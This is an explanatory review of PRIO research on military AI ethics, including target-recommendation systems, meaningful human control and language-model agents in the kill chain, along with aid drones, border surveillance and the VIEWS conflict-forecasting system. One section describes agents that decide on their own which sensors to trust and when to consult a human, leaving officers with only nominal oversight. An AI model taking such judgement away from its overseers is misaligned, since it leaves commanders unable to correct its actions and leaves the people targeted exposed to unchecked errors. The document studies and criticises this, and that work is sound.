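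Vallor took the idea of deskilling from Harry Braverman's 1974 study of factory work, which described how managers broke a craft into small tasks until workers no longer needed to know it. She argues that moral skills also need practice, and that soldiers can learn courage or discipline properly only in war. If machines do the fighting, in her view, the people who later supervise them will lack the experience to correct them.

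Hovd objects that this makes military virtue unrelated to ordinary virtue. Civilians could then hardly judge what an army does, which would undermine democratic control. Most soldiers also see too little combat to learn virtue from it. Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, the American pilot who landed his helicopter between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. Thompson's family had valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a boy scout and active in his church. Hovd suggests that this upbringing, and not just his military experience, prepared him to intervene. A single case cannot separate the two influences, but it makes it hard to believe that soldiers learn how to behave in war only by fighting.

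In Hovd's own theory, people can lose a skill without changing themselves. When the NBA widened the lane in front of the basket, tall players immediately lost part of their advantage. New technology can reduce an army's skill in the same way. Drones made air strikes cheaper and removed the danger to pilots, so the United States could carry out many more of them. The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, argued that the technology itself did not make the strikes unlawful. Hovd thinks Koh overlooked what the scale of the campaign did to people who lived under constant surveillance and threat. Military leaders are therefore the most likely to suffer from ethical deskilling, because they are responsible for the campaign as a whole.

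This usefully corrects a debate that concentrates on the operator. But Hovd does not show that the leaders failed to understand the effects of scale. They may have understood those effects and decided the campaign was worth it, which would be a moral failure but not a loss of skill.

### When software recommends the target

By 2024 PRIO's philosophers were paying more attention to decision-support systems that recommend targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent example, the Israeli system Lavender. It gives people a risk score based on data such as phone contacts, social media links and frequent changes of address, and ranks them for possible attack. Outsiders know about Lavender mostly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel says a human must approve every attack.

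Reichberg and Syse (2024), in *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, name five problems with such recommendations. A model may have learned accidental features of its training examples (overfitting), so that it works in one city but fails in another. It may misclassify someone, such as a civilian who keeps moving house to escape the bombing. The operator may receive too much information to absorb, may trust the software over other evidence (automation bias), or may stop checking after a long run of correct answers (automation complacency). Better models would reduce overfitting and misclassification but could make complacency worse. Reichberg and Syse recommend testing systems rigorously early in the design and collecting feedback from users during military training.

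PRIO's successor project, *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, starts from the same idea that the ethics of a weapon depend on much more than the moment of firing. It runs from January 2025 to June 2028 and is led by Reichberg and Jovana Davidovic, who also teaches at the University of Iowa. It covers the whole targeting process and the whole life of the software, from development and testing to purchase and use. Zaluska (2025) reports that the Research Council of Norway gave the project 11.5 million kroner, about a million dollars, and that the team will interview weapons developers about how they make decisions. The team plans to produce risk-assessment tools for manufacturers, investors, procurement staff and users.

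### What the human is for

Davidovic has long been sceptical of "meaningful human control". In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), Davidovic discusses CODE, an American programme for groups of drones that cooperate under one person's supervision. That person draws the search area, confirms each target and approves the plan of attack. If operators in tests kept rejecting correct recommendations because a nearby object looked like a school bus, the designers might remove the misleading information from the screen. The operators would then agree with the software and get better results, but Davidovic asks how much control they would still have once the designers had tuned the system to make them agree. The change would also create a safety problem, because the object might one day be a real school bus.

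She also sees no moral difference between choosing one target and defining a class of targets within an area, if the information is equally good. She judges the two methods by which works better. People who object to machine killing on grounds of dignity will not accept this, since they never claimed that human approval made strikes more accurate.

Much of the disagreement about human control comes from people wanting it for different reasons. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, identified five common purposes and argued that each calls for different institutions. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, extended this into a taxonomy, which PRIO (2025) summarises as the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. "Targets" here means the things a policy is supposed to govern.

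Suppose a system labels a truck as a probable rocket launcher and recommends a strike, and an officer has two minutes to respond. If the purpose of involving the officer is safety, the officer needs the original footage as well as the system's confidence percentage, and testers should measure whether officers actually catch mistakes. If the purpose is responsibility, the officer must understand enough to be fairly blamed and must be free to refuse. If it is dignity, someone has to think about the people in the truck, however accurate the system is. Human involvement might mean deliberating about this strike, or only ensuring that the software stays within the commander's intent, for example by considering only vehicles in one valley. A policy could cover the whole process, the model that produced the recommendation, or only the recommendation, as when a rule requires an officer to approve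 each strike.

The taxonomy makes a vague demand much easier to discuss, but it does not determine which purpose should take priority when purposes conflict. For example, if officers make the system less accurate, safety is a reason to remove them, even though dignity may be a reason to keep them.

### AI agents in the kill chain

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) applies this thinking to agents built on large language models. These agents can plan, use other software, check the results and try again. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. An early step is data fusion, which combines feeds from drones, satellites, intercepted messages and patrols into one picture. Older fusion software needed its goals in advance, but a commander could tell an agent in plain language that one of several trucks may hold a hostage. The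 agent might then find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes.

Agents are good at this work because they take the initiative, interpret messy information, break a goal into smaller goals, and remember earlier events. Davidovic argues that these same features take judgement away from people. The agent decides which sensor to trust, when it has enough evidence and when to ask a human. It may also respond differently to two situations that look identical to an officer, because it remembers something the officer does not know.

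Her minimum standard is that human judgement must form part of an ordinary explanation of why a particular target was hit. She compares the final decision-maker to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out his alibi. The officer's selection of evidence explains the charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. In her view, human judgement during development and testing is too remote to meet the standard, because the agent keeps adapting its plan. A human could supervise the agent in real time only with the help of another AI system, which would itself have to interpret what the agent was doing.

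Commanders have always relied on others to assemble their picture of the battlefield, but those others were people, whose judgement could be part of the explanation. Human analysts could restore some of that judgement by checking the raw data behind every proposed strike, but armies would then lose much of the speed that makes agents attractive. The argument therefore shows mainly that armies cannot have both human judgement and the full advantage in speed, rather than that human judgement is impossible. It is also partly a forecast, since Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management platform she uses as her model, runs on a language-model agent. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon promises agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

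Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, also find that human oversight often exists only in name, but they do not consider the main failure technological. They blame incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability, as well as the opacity of the systems. If they are right, new institutions could solve part of a problem that Davidovic attributes to the design of the agents.

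Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justify using such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions. In a summary for a company blog, she writes that a ban follows logically from her argument, but she rejects it as unrealistic because militaries are already building and buying the systems. Existing use is a weak reason on its own, since armies already had landmines when states banned them. She prefers better testing, safeguards that the language model does not interpret, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Her conclusion depends on the premise that human judgement is necessary, which she questioned in 2022. A reader who shares those earlier doubts could accept the agents and reject the requirement for human judgement. Davidovic also addresses how to reduce the ethical risks of autonomous and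 AI-enabled weapons in *Without a Human-in-the-Loop* (2026).

### Which AI?

Wood and colleagues object that much of this debate treats "AI" as one technology. A face-recognition system may be biased by people's appearance, while software that transcribes intercepted radio calls may misunderstand a local expression. A criticism of one does not necessarily apply to the other, and a single rule may not suit either. In a footnote, they cite Davidovic's 2025 article on clear communication as an example of using "AI tools" and "AI weapons" loosely.

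The criticism is fair about the wording, and the successor project's title has the same fault. It applies less to the taxonomy, which requires policymakers to specify what they are governing. The 2026 paper on agents, published about six weeks later, is also specific about the technology and the task. Wood and colleagues disagree more deeply with Davidovic about intelligence analysis. They think that software for such analysis need not displace human judgement about whom to kill as much as target recommendations can, whereas Davidovic thinks that much of that decision is made during the analysis.

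### Working with the military and industry

PRIO lists members of Warring with Machines from the US military academies at West Point and Annapolis, the Air Force Academy, the Naval War College and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, but none from a humanitarian organisation. One of them, George Lucas of the Naval Academy, edited Hovd's article for the journal. According to Zaluska, the successor project's partners include the Norwegian Red Cross, Georgetown University and Norway's defence and foreign ministries. Davidovic has been a fellow at the Naval Academy and is chief ethics officer of BABL AI. That company audits and certifies AI systems and sells advice on their responsible use (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Chief Ethics Officer Publishes Groundbreaking Paper in "Nature Machine Intelligence"*).

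These contacts give the researchers knowledge they could not easily get elsewhere. Davidovic's point about operators' screens depends on knowing how developers test a weapon, and interviews with manufacturers may reveal more such problems. But people who need access to the industry have a reason to ask how to build a weapon responsibly rather than whether to build it. Davidovic's preference for testing over a ban fits this pattern, and an auditing company could profit from stricter testing. However, she has also concluded that armed forces cannot justify using a kind of product that companies are now developing for them, which goes against those companies' interests. The project's risk-assessment tools will be a better test of its independence, because they will show whether a procurement officer who follows them could ever conclude that a weapon should not be bought.

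## Aid drones, border surveillance and conflict forecasting

PRIO's research on drones began with aid work. From May to December 2013, Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert led a pilot project on how mobile phones, satellite maps, biometric registration and drones were changing humanitarian relief. Marsh's brief on autonomous weapons came from the same project. PRIO's *Critical Humanitarian Technology* describes an aid sector that was very optimistic about new tools and a Norwegian government that had so far done little to make policy on them. Drone manufacturers had begun to market their products as "humanitarian", and Jumbert's team wanted to know how aid agencies should assess them.

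### What makes a drone "good"

Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, a legal scholar at PRIO and the University of Oslo, then edited *The Good Drone* (2016) with Jumbert. They argue that a story about life-saving drones developed alongside the familiar one about armed drones, and that advocates of drone warfare then used the life-saving story to make war look more humane.

In *Drones for Good?*, Sandvik, Jumbert and Lohne (2018) find that calling a drone "good" can mean that it costs less than a helicopter, sees more precisely than a person, reaches places a lorry cannot, or helps people in need. Comparing prices would test the first claim, but the last depends on who is flying the drone and why. Once people accept that a drone is humanitarian because it finds survivors, they may also call similar tasks humanitarian in quite different operations.

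When a flood or an earthquake has blocked roads and nobody knows which villages need help most, a small drone can photograph the damage, help search for survivors and show which routes are open. Relief workers used drones to survey damage after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and small, handheld models had their breakthrough after Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in 2013. Aid agencies mostly kept to natural disasters, because people in a war zone have good reason to fear a drone overhead. Even so, Sandvik wrote in The Cipher Brief's *Kristin Bergtora Sandvik* that the rise of the humanitarian drone had been "more of a whimper than a bang".

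The UN peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was severely criticised after M23 rebels took the city of Goma in 2012, and it later acquired a surveillance drone from the Italian company Selex ES. By the time the drone was ready, in November 2013, M23 was giving up its rebellion. In 2014 the drone spotted a boat capsizing on Lake Kivu and alerted peacekeepers, who intervened. Mission officials repeatedly told this story to journalists and to the PRIO researchers. The rescue was a real benefit, but the UN had bought the drone for a military mission, and aid organisations around Goma worried that residents could no longer tell military and humanitarian work apart.

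In 2014, a conservation group used a drone to guide rangers towards poachers in South Africa's Kruger National Park, and a ranger killed one of the poachers in a firefight. Sandvik and her co-authors object that counting animals and hunting people are morally different activities, even if the aircraft is the same.

Sandvik and her co-authors also think that the humanitarian drone makes the armed one more acceptable. There is good evidence that the industry hopes so. Its lobbyists resented news coverage of civilian deaths and liked to point out that drones also save lives. The researchers show that people make this argument, but they don't show that it persuades anyone. Voters may tolerate drone strikes simply because no pilot is at risk. There is no obvious sign that ambulance helicopters have made people more accepting of helicopter gunships, although gunships never had the image problem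 that armed drones have. To settle the matter, someone would have to measure whether people who hear about aid drones become more willing to support armed ones.

### Rescue and control at sea

Jumbert's own chapter in the book, "Creating the EU Drone", is about Europe's sea borders, where officials justify surveillance partly as a way to save migrants from drowning. Its subtitle gives three tasks for the drone: control, sorting, and search and rescue. PRIO also lists Jumbert on PERSEUS, a 2011–2015 project on protecting European borders and seas through "the intelligent use of surveillance".

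The same camera can serve all three purposes, which makes it hard to establish which one justifies its use. A drone that finds an overcrowded boat cannot pull anyone out of the water. It helps the passengers if a rescue ship gets the boat's position and takes them to a safe port, but it helps to control a border if a patrol boat gets the position and takes them back to the country they were fleeing.

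Events since then mostly support this analysis. In 2021 Frontex, the EU's border agency, began flying a large Heron drone from Malta over the central Mediterranean. Frontex maintains that its flights save lives. In 2022 Human Rights Watch and the research group Border Forensics reported that the Libyan coast guard tended to stop more boats on days when Frontex aircraft flew more. The coast guard takes the people it stops back to Libya, where many end up in abusive detention. This correlation doesn't show what would have happened without the flights, and some of those boats might have sunk unseen. The flights may therefore both save lives and help return people to danger. Whether a flight counts as rescue depends on whether Frontex's information reaches the Libyan coast guard or another ship.

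### Experiments on people who cannot refuse

More broadly, Sandvik criticizes aid agencies for testing unproven technology on people who are in no position to refuse. A patient can decline to join a drug trial and still get the ordinary treatment, an ethics committee has reviewed the trial, and somebody is liable if it goes wrong. A refugee who must have her eyes scanned to get food has none of these protections, even if she has signed a consent form.

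She wrote about such risks in a chapter for the World Disasters Report, which PRIO presents as offering concepts to help aid workers weigh drawbacks against opportunities. In a 2017 article with Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Sean Martin McDonald, she distinguished between managing a risk that a disaster has already created and introducing a new one. Their examples were biometrics, data modelling and cargo drones. The work continued in PRIO's *Do No Harm*, a project on "digital bodies", meaning the records through which an agency knows the people it helps. The project covered market logic in aid and the links between digitisation and security. PRIO also lists cybersecurity threats, profit motives and experimental practices among the project's subjects.

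On this view, good intentions are no substitute for legal duties. An agency would need rules on who owns and protects the data it collects, and people would need a way to get compensation for harm. *Drones for Good?* also discusses insurance against damage to third parties, pilot training, and whether communities know why a drone is overhead. A UN drone crash in Congo shows what happens without such protections. Eight months later, the mission had not collected the debris and was badly late in compensating the farmers whose fields the crash had destroyed. The UN is immune from lawsuits in national courts, so the farmers depended on the mission's goodwill.

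It seems reasonable to demand more evidence for aid tools when a mistake would be hard to undo. An aid worker could reply that waiting for proof also leads to deaths, and that nobody ran trials on clipboards and paper ration cards. That argument is strong for tools that do little lasting damage, such as a drone that photographs a bridge. It is much weaker for a biometric register, because a government that persecutes the people on the register might one day obtain it, and they can't change their fingerprints.

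Aid organisations have at least adopted the slogan "do no digital harm", though it does not give anyone a place to complain. According to PRIO's *Kristin Bergtora Sandvik*, a 2022 review by ALNAP, a network that monitors the humanitarian sector, found that the slogan had become an important imperative after contributions from Sandvik's project.

### How VIEWS makes a forecast

VIEWS, which PRIO runs with Uppsala University, forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict in particular places. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the system's funders, says the project handles no personal information. This distinguishes it from a targeting system like Lavender, which scores individuals.

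The forecasts start with data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose staff record violent events with their dates, places and a best estimate of the deaths. The records go back to 1989, and UCDP adds new ones every month. The main forecasts cover state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government.

VIEWS adds up these deaths by month for each country and for each cell in PRIO-GRID, which divides the world into half-degree squares, about 55 kilometres on each side near the equator. The country forecasts are global, while the cell forecasts have covered Africa and the Middle East. In 2024 the team expected to extend the cell forecasts to the whole world the following year, but it then found that its database could not support this without extensive rewriting.

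In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) supplied outside teams with about 100 predictors for each kind of unit. VIEWS uses data on past violence and on factors such as population by age, infant mortality, school enrolment and the political power of women.

The team trains many smaller models instead of one big one. Each pairs a group of predictors with an algorithm, as VIEWS sets out in its public code. One might use only data on past violence, and another data on political institutions. The researchers train the models on one period, test them on another, and combine them into an ensemble. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

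The forecasts give a predicted number of deaths for each country and cell in each month, from one to 36 months ahead, and the probability that violence will pass certain thresholds. The team has published new forecasts every month since July 2018. At first they predicted only whether violence would occur. ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities in armed conflict* (2022) introduced the predicted death counts.

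### Scoring a forecast

VIEWS has been moving towards forecasts that give a probability for every possible death toll, because countries with the same predicted average can face very different risks. Suppose one country has a 99 per cent chance of no deaths next month and a 1 per cent chance of 120, while another has an 80 per cent chance of one death and a 20 per cent chance of two. The average is 1.2 deaths in both, but only the first country is at risk of a massacre.

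To score such a forecast, the team mainly uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the number of people who died, and F(x) is the forecast probability that the toll would be x or lower. The bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise, as F(x) would in a perfect forecast. The score is the squared difference between F(x) and the bracket, added up over all possible tolls. A lower score is better, and a perfect forecast scores zero.

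*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which nobody dies in the first month and 101 people die in the second. Every month, forecast A gives a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 101. Forecast B gives a 50 per cent chance of no deaths and a 50 per cent chance of 120.

In the peaceful month, A is off by 0.1 across a range of 101 deaths, so its score is 0.1² × 101 = 1.01. B is off by 0.5 across a range of 120, so its score is 0.5² × 120 = 30. In the violent month, A is off by 0.9 and scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.81, while B again scores 30. B has the better average score, 30 compared with 41.41 for A.

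However, B wins only because half the months in the example are violent. If nine months out of ten were peaceful, A's average would fall to 9.09 while B's would stay at 30. In the real data, 87 per cent of country-months and about 99 per cent of cell-months have no deaths, so a forecaster who expects peace nearly everywhere has a large advantage.

### The prediction challenge

The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge, funded by the German foreign ministry, asked researchers to forecast probability distributions for the number of conflict deaths. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models. Using data up to April 2024, they forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Because one year is a small sample, they also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October.

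The entries used very different methods. One team looked for earlier wars in which deaths had risen and fallen in a pattern similar to the current one, and assumed future deaths would follow the same course. Another extracted 15 topics from more than six million newspaper articles, hoping to detect tension before it turned into violence. Others used transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

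The organisers also scored some very simple baselines, which need no theory of war at all. Their average CRPS for 2018–2023 was:

| Baseline | Countries | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies anywhere | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| The last known month repeats itself | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Any of the place's last 12 months may recur | 49.36 | 0.51 |
| The same, with neighbouring cells included | – | 0.45 |
| Any month from anywhere in the past 20 years | 56.17 | 0.45 |

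The second baseline did terribly because of 2023, when its country score was 679. The last month of data it had was October 2022, when the war in northern Ethiopia was extremely deadly. A truce followed in early November, but the baseline presumably went on predicting mass deaths throughout 2023.

PRIO reported that as of February 2025, with part of the forecast year scored, no team had beaten Conflictology, a baseline that uses death tolls from the last 12 months. It was in first place for both countries and cells. Among the entries, a model of countries moving between states of peace and war came closest for countries, and a combination of decision-tree models came closest for cells. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar result from an earlier competition, in which teams forecast changes in violence in Africa. On common measures, most of the models did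 worse than a forecast of no change.

The result is less damning than it sounds. The organisers added Conflictology after the challenge had begun and used it for comparison, not as an official benchmark. One team had entered a model with the same logic from the start. More importantly, Conflictology cannot warn of a new war, because it gives a zero chance of any deaths in a country that has had 12 peaceful months. It does well because peace and war both tend to continue and a few huge wars dominate the average score, but an aid agency that already knows about those wars would learn nothing from it.

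### How good are the forecasts?

Other researchers use VIEWS as a benchmark, and some nearly match it with much less data. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) presents a model that uses only the pattern of past violence. Over 36 months it outperformed a VIEWS model with all the components, and only the best VIEWS ensemble was marginally better. This suggests that data on politics and society add little to forecasts based on past violence, at least on average.

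The cell forecasts can also be imprecise about where violence will occur. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, but only seven cells reached that level. ShapeFinder, a rival model, predicted eight. This is a single example from a paper that promotes ShapeFinder, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

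For 2026, VIEWS predicted 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and the Palestinian territories and 4,300 in Sudan, according to Polskie Radio. The counts for 2025 then stood at 59,600, 14,000 and 7,200, so the forecasts implied that all three wars would become much less deadly. This may be partly because the forecasts average over possible futures, including some in which the fighting stops. The 2025 counts they started from were probably also too low. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) later put the 2025 toll of the war between Russia and Ukraine at 94,700 or more, though that figure seems to include deaths inside Russia and so is not strictly comparable with the earlier count for Ukraine. Uppsala published it in June 2026, so a full check of the 2026 forecasts will probably have to wait until the middle of 2027.

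### Why outbreaks are hard to predict

The outbreak of a war is harder to forecast than deaths in a continuing one, where last month's deaths are an excellent guide to next month's. A place that has been peaceful for years has no recent deaths to forecast from, and most other predictors change slowly. Poverty or weak institutions may show that one country is at greater risk than another, but they look almost the same in the month before a war as they did five years earlier. There are also few outbreaks to learn from, and each has its own trigger, such as a coup or a disputed election.

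Tension can last for a long time without turning into violence, so the most likely outcome for next month is nearly always peace. A model that must give one number will tend to predict zero deaths, or close to it, right up to the outbreak. This is the best argument for forecasting the whole distribution of possible death tolls. A rise from a 0.1 per cent to a 2 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths would leave the most likely outcome unchanged, but it might be enough for an aid agency to check its stocks. The agency would have to accept that 49 out of 50 such warnings would not be followed by deaths on that scale, even if the forecast was perfectly accurate.

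### Users and possible misuse

The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning, according to PRIO. PRIO rarely learns how, because the subject is politically sensitive, and it says it cannot find out what decisions the forecasts have influenced. In 2025 more than 2,300 users downloaded VIEWS data over 5,500 times from a UN data platform, which shows interest but not whether help arrived sooner. In its report to the funder, PRIO gave itself the highest rating for strengthening early warning, on the ground that VIEWS is the leading public system and free to use. Those reasons show that the forecasts are available, but not that they have had an effect. PRIO said it had involved local and national actors only to a "slight extent".

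The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is working with PRIO on a scheme that would release money before a food crisis when an index of conflict risk reaches an agreed level. The money could arrive much earlier because nobody would have to assess the damage first. The scheme had not started when PRIO reported on it in February 2026. Forecasting errors would do more harm under such a scheme. An analyst can ignore a strange forecast, but an automatic rule would pay out on a false alarm and withhold money from a place where the model had missed the danger.

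Misuse is a concern because the forecasts are public. A government could treat a high forecast for a restless province as a reason to send in troops or ban demonstrations, and provoke the violence it feared. Companies and aid agencies might pull out of an area with a high forecast, which would make people there poorer. Canada's defence department and military are also interested in forecasting and are running their own contest with training data from VIEWS, though PRIO stresses that this does not involve operational use of its forecasts.

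PRIO's report does not mention any case of such misuse, and some kinds are unlikely. A grid cell near the equator covers about 3,000 square kilometres, far too large an area to help anyone aim a weapon. But a government could still use the forecasts to plan a crackdown, and this is hard to rule out because PRIO does not know what governments do with them. If soldiers moved into a province after a warning and fighting followed, the deaths would make the forecast look accurate.
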